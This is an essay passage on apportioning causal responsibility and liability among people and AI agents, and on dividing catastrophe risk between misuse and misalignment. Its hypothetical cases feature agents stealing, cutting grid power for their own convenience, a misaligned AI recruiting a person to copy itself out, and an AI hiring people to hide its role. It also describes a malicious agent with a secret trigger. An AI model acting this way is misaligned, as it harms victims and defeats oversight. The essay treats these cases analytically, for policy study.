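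In *Causation Doesn't Come in Degrees*, Sartorio summarizes her argument against degrees of causation from *More of a Cause?* (2019). Her example is a dish made with black beans and cilantro. Any beans would have done, but no other herb would. The beans are a bigger part of the dish, so they come closer to being sufficient for it. The cilantro is irreplaceable, so it comes closer to being necessary. Sartorio sees no principled way to decide which of these measures counts. She concludes that contribution to an outcome is all-or-nothing, so it makes no sense to ask which ingredient contributed more.

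The same conflict arises between the theft and double-shutdown cases. The user's instruction was necessary but not sufficient for the theft, while the attacker's command was sufficient but not necessary for the blackout. Whether the instruction was "more of a cause" than the command depends on whether we measure necessity or sufficiency.

In *Degrees of Token Causality* (2026), Illari, Lagnado and Kleinberg reply that people use degrees of causation all the time and don't need a single correct measure to do so. They cite an experiment in which people judged businesses that dumped waste. People rated each business as less of a cause when there were more of them, but were no less confident in their answers, so the lower ratings weren't just a sign of doubt. Degrees are also useful in science. A well-known map of the influences on obesity has 108 factors, and a list that long doesn't help much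 unless somebody can say which ones matter most. Goh also defends degrees in *It's Difficult to Explain Away the Appearance That Causation Comes in Degrees* (2023) but, according to Illari and colleagues, accepts that some contributions cannot be ranked against each other.

The two sides are closer on liability than this suggests, because Illari and colleagues agree with Sartorio that degrees of causation cannot determine degrees of moral responsibility. If several measures of causation are legitimate, every defendant will pick the one that gives it the lowest degree, and a court will need a reason other than causation to choose between them.

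### Calculating a degree and a share

Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed one measure in 2004:

degree of responsibility = 1/(k + 1)

An act that was a cause of the outcome has a degree of responsibility of 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes that would make the act decisive. An act that is already decisive scores 1, and an act that was not a cause scores 0. In Halpern's example, a candidate wins an election 11–0. Five voters would have to switch sides before any one of the remaining votes decided the result, so each voter's degree is 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, each of the six supporters scores 1.

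In the seven-of-ten case, three other agents would have to hold back before any one agent became decisive, so each agent's degree is 1/4. The ten degrees add up to 2.5, so they cannot be shares of the damage.

Chockler and Halpern measure blame separately, by averaging the degree of responsibility over everything the person thought might happen. In Halpern's example, only one of the ten marksmen in a firing squad has live bullets, and nobody knows which. That marksman has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10. If the user in the theft case thought there was a one-in-a-million chance of a theft, he has a degree of responsibility of 1 and a degree of blame of one in a million. Halpern notes that a court may care more about what a person should have believed than what the person did believe.

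Lloyd Shapley published the Shapley value in 1953 as a way to divide the total a group earns by working together. To divide a harm, the method adds the contributors one at a time and assigns the whole harm to the one whose arrival makes it happen. Each contributor's share is the average of what it is assigned over all possible orders.

Suppose a flaw in an AI model makes its agents steal, and two users separately tell such agents to make money. Either request alone would have led an agent to empty the same account, so the loss required the flaw and at least one of the requests.

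| Order of joining | What completes the loss |
|---|---|
| flaw, user A, user B | user A's request |
| flaw, user B, user A | user B's request |
| user A, flaw, user B | the flaw |
| user A, user B, flaw | the flaw |
| user B, flaw, user A | the flaw |
| user B, user A, flaw | the flaw |

The flaw completes the conditions for the loss in four of the six orders, so its share is 2/3 and each user's is 1/6. The flaw's degree of responsibility is 1. Each user's is 1/2, because one user's request is decisive only if the other's is removed.

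| Case | Degree of responsibility | Shapley share |
|---|---|---|
| Theft: user, agent | 1, 1 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| Double shutdown: attacker's agent, maintenance agent | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| Seven of ten: each agent | 1/4 | 1/10 |
| Flaw with two users: flaw, user A, user B | 1, 1/2, 1/2 | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 |

The Shapley shares are the same for the theft and the double shutdown. In the theft, the harm happens when the last contributor joins, and in the double shutdown, when the first one does. With two contributors, each is first in half of the orders and last in the other half. Readers cannot tell from the shares alone whether stopping one contributor would have prevented the harm, so the degree of responsibility is more useful for deciding what to fix.

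Shapley shares can also go wrong when one cause preempts another. For the darkness at 3:30, the earlier-shutdown case has the same table as the double shutdown. A calculation from that table therefore gives the attacker's agent half of the blackout, although its command never reached a live grid. The degree of responsibility avoids this if the causal model records which command cut the power. The maintenance agent then scores 1 and the attacker's agent 0.

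Shapley shares also depend on how the contributors are listed, a weakness that matters more in court. If we list the AI system in the theft case as two components, a model and a tool, there are three necessary contributors and the user's share falls from 1/2 to 1/3. His conduct is the same, and his degree of responsibility is still 1. Participants in Carro and Lagnado's experiments also rated the user as less of a cause when the AI had two named parts. Adding the bank's decision to offer online accounts would reduce his share again. In court, who counts as a contributor is a legal decision, and it has to be made before anyone can calculate the shares.

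Engineers have proposed other measures. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2025) presents one for robots and vehicles moving among people. If a robot cuts in front of a pedestrian, its score depends on how much this reduces the pedestrian's collision-free options, compared with the move people would normally expect from the robot. A robot that makes the expected move scores zero by definition. Because the causal score already includes a standard of conduct, a court that then adjusted it for fault could count the robot's departure from that standard twice.

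### Audita and the record of what each agent did

Calculating these numbers for a real incident requires a record that the parties can't edit undetected. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) describes software that supplies both the record and the calculation for groups of AI agents and robots. Each message carries its author's digital signature, lists the earlier messages it acts on and states the effect its author intends. The software seals the messages into a log, so anyone can detect later changes.

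After an accident, Audita discards commands whose intended effects never reached the harm and applies the modified Halpern–Pearl definition of causation to the rest. Each cause gets the grade 1/(number of facts changed + number of facts frozen), and each agent or person gets the highest grade of any cause that includes one of their messages. Because only the highest grade counts, nobody can change their score by splitting one command into three. Finally, for each proposed cause, the software reruns the incident without it and reports it only if the risk of harm falls by a set amount.

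The order of these steps matters. In the earlier-shutdown case, the modified definition has to freeze the fact that the attacker's command never cut off a live grid, and doing so would lower the maintenance agent's grade to 1/2. Audita removes the attacker's command first, so the grade stays at 1.

Du and Chen prove that their definition identifies the same causes as the NESS test in models where adding an act never prevents the harm. In the seven-of-ten case, for example, a group whose removal prevents the crash must include at least one agent from every possible set of seven. The smallest such groups have four agents, and each of the ten agents belongs to at least one. So the NESS causes are exactly the members of the smallest groups whose removal prevents the harm. The grade also depends on the size of these groups, which the NESS test does not measure.

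Audita treats involvement and fault separately. It checks each party's conduct against duties registered in advance, and holds a party culpable only if the party broke a duty and its conduct was a cause of the harm. Suppose one agent properly orders a robot to move, a person walks into its path, and a supervising agent fails to send the stop command it had a duty to send. Both agents get a grade of 1, but only the supervisor is culpable. An agent that skipped a required safety review has broken a duty, but it isn't culpable for the accident if its command never took effect.

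This separation matters because a wrongdoer can turn an innocent party into a but-for cause. A malicious agent could follow a secret rule to send a dangerous command only after it receives a certain harmless message from another agent. Without the harmless message there would have been no accident, so the agent that sent it gets a grade of 1. Du and Chen simulated 600 incidents using this trick and a related one. The innocent agent's grade was 1 in every incident, but Audita never found it culpable. No purely causal test, including the but-for test, can clear the innocent agent here, because its message was a cause.

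In one experiment, language models worked in teams on school mathematics problems. One model planned, three solved the problem, one combined their answers and one checked the result. Du and Chen planted faults and measured how far each method's grades were from the correct ones. The error was 0.589 for a language model asked to name the culprit, 0.223 for Shapley shares, and 0.159 for the version of Audita that doesn't need to know the right answer to the problem. In 138 of 145 failures, a solver and the model that combined the answers were both causes. (The paper gives a range of 95% to 98% for its three batches of failures, but one batch was 43 out of 47, or 91%.)

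Audita made no errors on simulated factory accidents, but the correct grades were Chockler and Halpern's degrees, limited to parties that had broken a duty. The perfect score shows that the software calculates this quantity properly, but not that liability should be divided by it. If the target had been Shapley shares, the Shapley method would have had the perfect score. Even with Chockler and Halpern's degrees as the target, Shapley shares were more accurate than Audita with the weakest of the three models tested.

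When Du and Chen gave language models accidents that nobody had caused, the models named a culprit in every run, even though they could answer "none". When Du and Chen kept the causal facts the same and changed only the registered duties, the finding of fault changed in about 70% of cases. So even a perfect causal analysis would leave most of the argument about fault unresolved.

Audita's guarantees assume that investigators can rerun every component exactly, that agents influence each other only through the recorded channel, and that nobody steals a signing key. Many companies use AI models that run on someone else's servers, where an exact rerun may be impossible, leaving them with only statistical evidence. When Du and Chen moved 31% of the coordination off the record, about 0.16 of the responsibility disappeared from the results, although none of it moved to innocent parties. In the Hugging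 Face break-in, a log like Audita's would have missed the agents' messages unless it covered the software service that carried them. The calculation also takes much longer as possible causes are added, rising from about one second for eight to about a minute for fourteen, so an exact search through 688 agents is infeasible without shortcuts.

To design their factory accidents, Du and Chen collected 42 public records of robot accidents, mostly from American workplace-safety agencies. Every accident with several failures was conjunctive, meaning that all the failures were necessary, as in the theft case. This is some evidence that but-for causation works well in practice and that overdetermined cases like the double shutdown are rare. But the sample is small and mostly concerns industrial robots working alone. Overdetermination may be more common among AI agents, because many copies of the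 same model can make the same mistake at the same time.

### Dividing one harm between two risks

Investigators cannot rerun a patient's life as they sometimes can rerun software. Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome*, propose a method for such cases, using Norwegian data on lung cancer. Among 10,000 people who neither smoked nor were exposed to asbestos, 12 had the disease. The figure was 95 for those who only smoked, 67 for those with only asbestos exposure, and 451 for those with both.

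If neither exposure ever prevents cancer, a worker who had both and developed lung cancer must belong to one of five types. A basic rule divides responsibility equally between the exposures that made a difference for his type.

| What would have given this worker cancer | Smoking | Asbestos | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the two exposures together | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Either exposure alone | 50% | 50% | 0% |
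| Smoking, with or without asbestos | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Asbestos, with or without smoking | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| He would have developed it anyway | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Nobody knows which type he is, so Luo and colleagues average over the types. Of the 451 cases, 12 would have happened anyway, which leaves 439 to divide. Smoking alone causes 28 more cases than asbestos alone (95 − 67), so they assign smoking 28 more of the 439, which makes 233.5 cases for smoking and 205.5 for asbestos. As shares of the 451, that is 51.8% for smoking, 45.6% for asbestos and 2.7% for the background.

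The data do not show how many workers belong to each type, but this does not change the answer. One worker from each of the top two rows affects all four cancer rates exactly as much as one worker from each of the next two rows, and either pair counts as one full case for smoking and one for asbestos.

The equal split is the Shapley value for each type, and the average across types is also a Shapley value. The shares therefore total 100%, whereas one-factor probabilities of causation can total more than 100% when two factors interact. Suppose agents steal in 1 of 1,000 test runs normally, 4 with a risky setting on, 3 with an aggressive goal, and 12 with both. When both are present, the one-factor formula gives 75% for the setting and 67% for the goal. The two-factor method gives 50% for the setting, 42% for the goal and 8% for the background. These figures assume that neither factor ever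 prevents a theft.

The result also depends on the rule for dividing responsibility within each type, which the data can't determine. Luo and colleagues try four rules on the same cancer data, and smoking's share ranges from 33% to about 62%. One rule, which favors workers, gives asbestos 20% of the responsibility even when smoking alone would have caused the cancer, on the ground that exposing workers to asbestos is a wrong. That may be a good reason to make an employer pay, but it has little to do with what caused this worker's cancer.

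A legal example is *Sienkiewicz v Greif* (2011). Enid Costello died of mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes, after breathing small amounts of asbestos in the factory where she worked and traces of it in the outside air. Her work had raised her risk by only 18%, far short of doubling it. The UK Supreme Court still held the employer liable for all the damages, because it had materially increased her risk.

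Luo and colleagues don't calculate shares for the case. If the two sources simply added to her risk, and she would not have developed the disease without asbestos, the employer's share is roughly 0.18/1.18, or 15%. English courts apply this exception mainly to mesothelioma, where science cannot show which fibers caused the disease. A court would have to extend it to cover an AI developer that had only increased a risk.

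### Who pays each share

A judge or jury normally assigns percentages of fault rather than calculating Shapley shares or degrees of responsibility, and separate rules determine who pays what. Under comparative fault, the victim's own percentage reduces the compensation, and in many American states a victim who is mostly at fault gets nothing. The strangers in the theft case did nothing wrong, so this rule would not reduce their compensation.

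The percentages may be quite different from any causal share. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, the 2025 case about a fatal crash on Autopilot, the jury assigned 33% of the fault to Tesla and 67% to the driver. According to the jury's findings, the crash would not have happened without both the driver's inattention and the failings of Tesla's system. Each therefore had a degree of responsibility of 1 and a Shapley share of 1/2, so the jury's percentages must reflect a judgment that the driver behaved worse.

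The jury valued the victims' losses at $129 million, which made Tesla's share about $42.6 million. It also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla, for a total of about $243 million. Tesla said it would appeal. The driver, who had settled with the victims separately, was responsible for the other $86 million. Tesla did not have to cover his share, because Florida has abolished joint and several liability in most negligence cases and each defendant pays only its own percentage. Under joint and several liability, the victims could have collected the driver's share from Tesla.

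When one party can't pay, some states compromise by redistributing its share among the others in proportion to their fault. Suppose a jury assigns 60% of the fault to a user who can't pay, 30% to a developer and 10% to a victim who had reused a password. The user's 60% is split three to one between the developer and the victim, so the developer bears 75% of the loss and the victim 25%. If the victim was not at fault, the developer pays for the whole loss.

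Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, a party that failed to protect someone from the specific risk of a deliberate wrong is liable for the wrongdoer's share as well as its own. If a developer carelessly left out a safeguard against hacking, and a user then told the agent to hack bank accounts, the developer would owe the user's share of the damages too. The rule doesn't apply if the user never meant any harm, so, oddly, a developer could owe less for harm caused by a misaligned agent than for harm caused by a user's misuse.

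Courts can instead divide liability in proportion to risk. In *Barker v Corus* (2006), the House of Lords held that each employer that had exposed a worker to asbestos should pay only for its share of the total risk. Some employers had gone out of business, so victims would have lost those shares. Parliament reversed the decision for mesothelioma within months, which is why the employer in *Sienkiewicz* owed full damages. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), a woman could not identify which company had made the drug that injured her, and the California Supreme Court let her recover damages from several manufacturers in proportion to their market shares. A similar rule might help the strangers in the theft case if several companies' agents had the same tendency to steal and no log showed which one took the money.

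The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, which expressly covers software, settles some of these questions for defective products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. When a defect and a third party's act together cause damage, the third party's role does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the victim, although the manufacturer may be able to recover some of the compensation from the third party. The directive's preamble gives the example of someone exploiting a security weakness in a product. The victim's own carelessness can still reduce what the victim receives.

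The victim must still establish a defect and a causal link to the damage, although courts can presume either when the technology makes proof excessively difficult. National courts might also disagree about whether a defect "caused" damage that a criminal inflicted on purpose. The directive covers death, injury, property damage and loss of personal data, but not money missing from an account, so it probably wouldn't help the strangers in the theft case. It could help someone hurt when an intruder took control of a household robot through a software flaw.

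Suppose someone suffers a $100,000 injury, and a careless developer is 40% at fault and a careless user 60%. Some jurors also want to blame the AI system.

| Rule | If the user has no money | If the jury would like to give the AI a share |
|---|---|---|
| Each party pays only its own percentage | the victim gets $40,000 | the victim loses that share unless the court gives it to somebody who can pay |
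| Joint and several liability | the developer pays $100,000 | the developer pays $100,000 |
| Liability in proportion to risk | the victim gets only the developer's share of the risk | the AI's share goes to the developer if its work created that risk, and otherwise to nobody |
| EU directive, if the AI product was defective | the developer pays $100,000 | the AI is the product, so its behavior does not reduce the developer's liability |

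Where each party pays only its own percentage of the damages, how the AI's share is treated can matter as much as the verdict. California's AB 316 probably prevents a defendant from assigning fault to the AI, but in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment, removing the AI often moved its share to the victim or the user. A judge could make this shift less likely by telling jurors to count the AI's behavior as part of the conduct of the company that built or deployed it, to the extent that the company's carelessness made the behavior possible.

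If two companies supply parts of one AI system and both are liable for the same damage, the directive lets the victim recover full compensation from either. Splitting a system into a model and a tool could change how the companies share the cost, but it would not reduce what the victim receives as long as one of them can pay.

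## Assigning catastrophes to sources of risk

People who plan for catastrophes, unlike a court examining a single past harm, must consider many possible events, most of which will never happen. They often sort these by source of risk. For example, a government might conclude that a third of the danger from AI comes from misuse and half from misalignment, and divide its safety budget to match.

Assigning a catastrophe to a source of risk is easy when it results purely from misuse or purely from misalignment, but much harder when people and AI systems both contribute, as in the theft and double-shutdown cases.

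### How current classifications handle joint causes

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, sort risks mainly by who has bad intent. The paper is Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm to humanity, and it has four risk areas:

| Risk area | What happens | What drives it |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user deliberately gets the AI system to cause harm, against the developer's intent | a hostile user |
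| Misalignment | The AI system knowingly causes harm, against the developer's intent | a hostile AI system |
| Mistakes | The AI system causes harm without realizing it | a complicated world |
| Structural risks | Many people, organizations or AI systems interact harmfully, with no single one at fault | incentives and culture |

The theft case is misalignment if the agent "knew" that the developer would not want it to steal. Shah and colleagues use "know" very broadly. A system knows the reason for its behavior if that reason is present in the system or its training and the system could in principle predict it, even if it cannot put the reason into words. An agent that learned in training to get money by any available means is therefore misaligned. If nobody told an AI system that a user was at a funeral and it joked about death, it has only made a mistake.

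In the double-shutdown case, the attacker's shutdown is misuse, but the maintenance agent's could be a mistake or misalignment, depending on why it cut the power. One of the paper's examples of a mistake is an agent that burns out a power line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance. If the maintenance agent lacked a similar fact, its shutdown was a mistake. If it had learned that its work goes faster when the grid is off, the shutdown was misalignment.

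The double shutdown also meets part of the definition of a structural risk, since changing one person's behavior or one system's alignment would not have kept the power on. But Shah and colleagues add that nobody intends structural harms, and the attacker intended this one. The seven-of-ten case fits the definition better, although Shah and colleagues mostly have slower processes in mind.

"An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security", a 2025 paper from Google DeepMind, sorts risks into four areas: misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. It describes these areas as "neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive", and gives the example of a misaligned AI system that recruits a malicious person to help it copy itself out of the developer's computers. For mixed cases, it recommends the precautions for each area involved. That is sensible for a company planning precautions, but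 a forecaster can't use these areas to divide the risk of catastrophe into percentages that add up to 100%.

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) collects 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks and labels most of them by which entity causes the risk. It attributes 42% to AI systems, 38% to humans and 21% to "other". Each risk gets exactly one label. The theft case belongs in "other", which combines risks that arise from interaction between humans and AI with risks whose cause the original framework left unclear.

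The double shutdown doesn't fit any of the three labels. The attacker and the maintenance agent never interacted, and each did enough to cause the blackout alone, so "human" and "AI" are both right, but the repository allows only one. Its label for intent has a similar problem. Under that label, a risk is intentional if the harm is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal. The loss in the theft case was an expected outcome of the agent's plan but not of the user's request.

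Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that assigning risks to humans or AI is a simplification, but they suggest that regulators could address the human share with training requirements and the AI share with technical standards. The percentages are a poor guide for such regulation because they measure how often other writers described a kind of risk, not how likely or severe it is.

*Astra* (2026), another framework for assessing AI risk, also combines entity and intent. It assigns responsibility to the AI system if a failure is intrinsic to the design, and to the end user if harm results from intentional human action. By these criteria, the AI system is responsible in the theft case. The double shutdown fits both descriptions.

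Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, classify harms to whole societies by accountability. They go through a series of questions about the people who created the technology, which lead to six types:

- **Diffusion of responsibility:** no single group is mainly accountable for creating the technology.
- **Bigger than expected:** one group is, but it didn't expect a major impact on society.
- **Worse than expected:** it expected a major impact but no substantial risk.
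- **Willful indifference:** it anticipated harm but didn't intend it.
- **Criminal weaponization:** it intended harm and wasn't acting for a state.
- **State weaponization:** it intended harm and was acting for a state.

This can be applied to the theft case by scaling it up to millions of accounts. If the developer had no warning, the harm would be worse than expected. If it had seen 4 thefts in 1,000 test runs and released the agent anyway, that would be willful indifference. None of the questions is about the user. However, the paper's discussion of criminal weaponization includes people who repurpose somebody else's technology, such as software for delivery drones, so a user who ordered the theft might fall into that category.

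If different companies built the two agents in the double shutdown, the blackout falls under diffusion of responsibility. Critch and Russell also put the 2010 "flash crash" there, in which trading algorithms from many companies interacted and wiped more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes. The comparison is odd, because the responsibility of an attacker who wanted a blackout is not diffuse. If one company built both agents, the same events fall under a different type.

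Every harm has a place in this classification. Critch and Russell note that this alone doesn't make a classification useful, since we could also sort all harms by whether they happened on a prime-numbered day of the month. Their classification does cover developers that want to cause harm, which Shah and colleagues' areas seem to leave out, because misuse and misalignment in the Google DeepMind paper both go against the developer's intent.

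The EU AI Act avoids the problem because its definition of a serious incident doesn't name a source. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* quotes the definition, which covers any incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" certain harms. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* lists these harms as death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment.

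"Directly or indirectly" covers long chains of causes but doesn't settle overdetermination, so the maintenance agent's provider could still blame the attacker. A blackout that lasts an afternoon may not be irreversible either. In the theft case, the victims' losses might count as serious harm to property. It is harder to say whether an all-purpose agent is a "high-risk" system, the category to which Article 73 applies. Draft guidance on that article, the European Commission's *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), leaves out the most powerful general-purpose models, whose providers have a separate duty to report.

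According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission has said that a report under that separate duty is not an admission of wrongdoing. If the same principle applies to high-risk systems, a broad definition does little harm, because two providers could report the same blackout without either accepting blame.

### Six points of risk

Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 6% chance of an AI catastrophe in the coming decades. The next table divides those six percentage points by what the catastrophe would involve, using invented figures. "Hostile people" are people trying to cause a catastrophe, and "AI misbehavior" means an AI system acting in ways that nobody responsible for it wants.

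| Kind of catastrophe | Points of risk | Points in which hostile people are a cause | Points prevented by removing hostile people | Shapley share of hostile people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile people alone | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| AI misbehavior alone | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both needed | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Either enough | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| **Total** | **6** | **5 (83%)** | **4 (67%)** | **3 (50%)** |

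In an example of "both needed", an attacker tells an agent to black out one city, and the agent spreads the attack across a continent, which the attacker neither wanted nor could have done himself. An example of "either enough" is the double shutdown on a larger scale. Making "both needed" the larger of the two is a reasonable guess, because every robot accident in Du and Chen's collection that involved several failures required all of them.

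The figures for AI misbehavior are the same. It is a cause in 83% of the risk, removing it would prevent 67%, and its Shapley share is 50%. The two sources' shares therefore add up to 167%, 133% or 100%, depending on the measure.

When we count causes, the four points that involve both sources appear twice, so the total is 10 points out of 6. When we count what removing a source would prevent, the three "both needed" points appear twice, because removing either source prevents them. The "either enough" point doesn't appear, because the remaining source would still cause the catastrophe. The total is therefore 6 + 3 − 1 = 8. If "either enough" were the larger category, this measure would add up to less than 100%. Shapley shares always add up to 100% because they divide each joint point between the two sources.

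All three percentages are correct. A journalist could report that hostile people are involved in 83% of the risk, and an official could say that stopping them would remove 67% of it. Both would be describing the same forecast. Subtracting either figure from 100% does not give the share of the risk due to misalignment.

The 83% is also the hardest to check. A forecaster could estimate the risk with both sources present (6), without hostile people (2) and without AI misbehavior (2). If neither source ever prevents a catastrophe and there is no risk without them, those estimates fit several different worlds:

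| Each source alone | Both needed | Either enough | Points in which hostile people are a cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 (67%) |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 (83%) |
| 0 | 4 | 2 | 6 (100%) |

In every row, removing hostile people prevents 4 points and their Shapley share is 3. Luo and colleagues' formula for lung cancer gives the same 50%. So two people could agree about the effect of every possible precaution and still disagree about how often hostile people would be a cause.

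### Fixing one source changes the value of fixing the other

In the original example, completely fixing one source prevents 4 points, and fixing the other afterward prevents only the remaining 2. If "either enough" is the large category, the second fix prevents more than the first.

| | Both needed 3, either enough 1 | Both needed 1, either enough 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Prevented by fixing one source | 4 | 2 |
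| Prevented by then fixing the other | 2 | 4 |

When most catastrophes need both sources, work on misuse is partly a substitute for work on misalignment. When either source is enough, each kind of work makes the other more valuable. In the right-hand column, a funder who evaluates the two projects separately would see a benefit of 2 percentage points for each and might fund neither, although together they would remove the whole 6% risk.

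Real precautions rarely eliminate a source of risk. Suppose one program stops hostile people half the time and another independently stops AI misbehavior half the time. Either program alone reduces the original risk from 6 points to 4. Both together reduce it to 2.5, so the program that starts second prevents 1.5 points instead of 2.

A fix for one source can also make the other worse, which the table doesn't account for. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current methods for aligning AI systems plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. For example, an agent that reliably does what its user wants is also more useful to a terrorist. If eliminating AI misbehavior made hostile people more capable and added 1.5 points to the risk they pose alone, it would lower the total risk by 2.5 points instead of 4.

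Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think that particular alignment methods increase misuse, but that alignment need not do so in principle. To reduce the danger of misuse, they recommend more robust systems, AI control methods and, above all, good governance. Whether or not they are right, a forecaster needs to estimate the effect of a specific precaution, because "removing misalignment" could mean several things with different side effects.

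### Fault trees and importance measures

Safety engineers often analyze failures that have several possible causes by drawing a fault tree, a diagram with the failure at the top and the events that could lead to it underneath. An "and" gate joins events that must all happen, and an "or" gate joins events when any one of them is enough. Engineers at Bell Labs used the method in a 1961 study of missile launch controls.

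A fault tree's minimal cut sets are the smallest sufficient sets used in the NESS test, so the theft case has one such set and the double shutdown has two. An engineer lists the possible sets in advance, but a court applying NESS considers only conditions that actually existed.

Critch and Russell compare their taxonomy to a fault tree because both are meant to leave nothing out. But their taxonomy puts each harm under one type, whereas several branches of a fault tree can be true at once. An engineer can mark both commands in the double shutdown as having happened, without choosing between them.

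Engineers also have two standard measures of how much an event matters that match columns in the six-point table. Fussell–Vesely importance is the share of the risk in which the event belongs to a cut set that occurs. For hostile people it is 5/6, or 83%. Risk reduction worth is the total risk divided by the risk that would remain if the event could never happen. For hostile people it is 6/2, or 3, so removing them would prevent two thirds of the risk.

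Some engineers calculate Fussell–Vesely importance from the risk that removal would prevent, which would give 67% here. This is a close approximation for most machines, because two sufficient causes rarely occur at the same time, but it could be a bad one for AI systems. Suppose each of two grid agents has a 1% chance of wrongly cutting the power during a storm. If their failures are independent, both fail in one storm out of 10,000. If half of each agent's failures come from a flaw in a model they share, both fail in about one storm out of 200, or 50 times as often.

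Engineers handle this by adding the shared flaw to the fault tree as a separate event. It is then a cut set by itself, and fixing it may be easier than fixing either agent. But an ordinary fault tree, like a truth table, leaves out timing, so it can't distinguish the earlier shutdown from the double shutdown.

### Risk factors that affect every category

Some dangers can't be assigned to one kind of catastrophe because they make several kinds more likely. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord calls these existential risk factors, borrowing from public health, where smoking is a risk factor for many diseases but not a disease. His main example is war between great powers, which could lead people to build and use technologies that would destroy humanity's future, even if the war itself did not. To measure a factor, we compare the total risk as things stand with what it would be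 if the factor were as low as possible.

Competition among AI developers is probably another such source of risk. Suppose that without a race, the four kinds of catastrophe in the example would carry 0.8, 0.5, 1.5 and 0.7 points of risk. The total would be 3.5 instead of 6, so the race contributes 2.5 points, or 42%. Hostile people contribute more by the same measure, 4 points, but an agreement might slow a race, while nobody knows how to remove every hostile person from the world.

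Since the race causes catastrophes through hostile people and AI misbehavior, its 42% overlaps with their shares and shouldn't be added to them. Lists of risks often mix underlying causes like the race with more direct ones. The repository, for example, lists "competitive dynamics" and "governance failure" beside cyberattacks and AI systems that pursue their own goals, which is a little like listing smoking beside lung cancer. This is harmless in a checklist but would be misleading in a pie chart, because the slices would overlap.

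In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) treat organizational failure and competitive deployment as pathways to catastrophe alongside misuse and misalignment. They also name conditions that affect each pathway's severity, such as how much access AI systems have to the outside world and how well society could recover. They note that blocking a step on one pathway leaves other routes to examine, and they warn against combining everything into one equation. The six-point example is open to that criticism because it counts very different catastrophes in the same units. It is useful for showing how the measures give different results, but not for estimating the real danger.

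### Five ways to assign a joint catastrophe

There are at least five ways to assign the six points. In this table, "cheapest prevention" assumes that fixing the AI costs less than stopping hostile people.

| Way of assigning | Hostile people | AI misbehavior | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| By human intent | 5 | 1 | none |
| By the last free act, if only people can act freely | 5 | 0 | 1, with no one to assign it to |
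| By cheapest prevention | 1 | 4 | 1, which needs both fixes |
| Under every source | 5 | 5 | none, but the total is 10 |
| With a joint category | 1 | 1 | 4 joint |

The points assigned to AI misbehavior range from 0 to 5 even when people agree on the facts. People should therefore check that they assign cases caused jointly by people and AI systems in the same way before arguing about whether misuse or misalignment is the bigger threat.

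**Intent** is the natural choice for assigning blame but a bad guide to prevention. Criminal law already depends on it, and most people think someone who tries to cause a catastrophe is worse than someone who fails to prevent one. But a developer that saw only 1 point under AI misbehavior might not bother to fix the misbehavior, although doing so would prevent 4. Intent can also be hard to identify. Critch and Russell point out that when a catastrophe involves several AI systems with different creators, there may be no single intention behind it.

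**The last free act** is also a criterion for assigning blame, and it usually gives a single answer. It applies Hart and Honoré's principle about later voluntary acts to a whole range of events. When a misaligned AI system plans a catastrophe and recruits a malicious person to carry out the last step, this criterion wrongly counts the catastrophe as a human crime. A capable AI system could therefore keep the catastrophes it plans out of the statistics on misalignment by hiring people. If an AI system's own choices can count as free, the label depends on who acted last, which is little help in deciding what to fix.

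**Cheapest prevention** is designed for deciding what to do. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, come close to recommending it. Their report for the Australian government identifies who is in a position to act on each risk it examines. The answer depends on how the agents are governed:

- One organization that runs all the agents can change any of them.
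- Organizations that share a platform have to rely partly on common rules.
- On the open internet there may be nobody in charge.

The seven-of-ten case fits the middle description. The operator of the shared system could limit the load from agents, which is easier than getting ten customers to adjust ten agents. Reid and colleagues also look for risks that no existing actor can address, which are useful for governments to know about. They don't examine cases in which a person breaks the agreed rules, so their analysis doesn't cover deliberate misuse.

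The strongest objection to cheapest prevention is that its attributions change whenever costs do. Suppose fixing the AI costs $8 billion and stopping hostile people costs $12 billion. If better screening of users cuts the cost of stopping hostile people to $7 billion, three points move from misalignment to misuse, although no catastrophe has become more or less likely. Cheapest prevention is also unfair for assigning blame, because it can blame a victim who could have prevented the harm more cheaply than the person who caused it. And no single fix prevents the "either enough" point, so the rule cannot assign it to one source.

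**Counting an event under every source** is good for finding weaknesses. A planner who sees 5 points under each heading knows that both deserve attention. Shah and colleagues take much the same approach to mixed cases when they recommend using the precautions for each area. The EU's reporting rules could also work this way, with each provider reporting the same event. But readers will add the figures up and conclude that the risk is 10%. Publishing the correct total beside these figures helps only if people quote both.

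A more serious problem is deciding what counts as a source. If "the existence of the internet" were on the list, it might be a cause in all six points. The counts are meaningful only if someone first limits the list to things worth changing. That choice depends on what people can realistically do, so the question of prevention comes in anyway.

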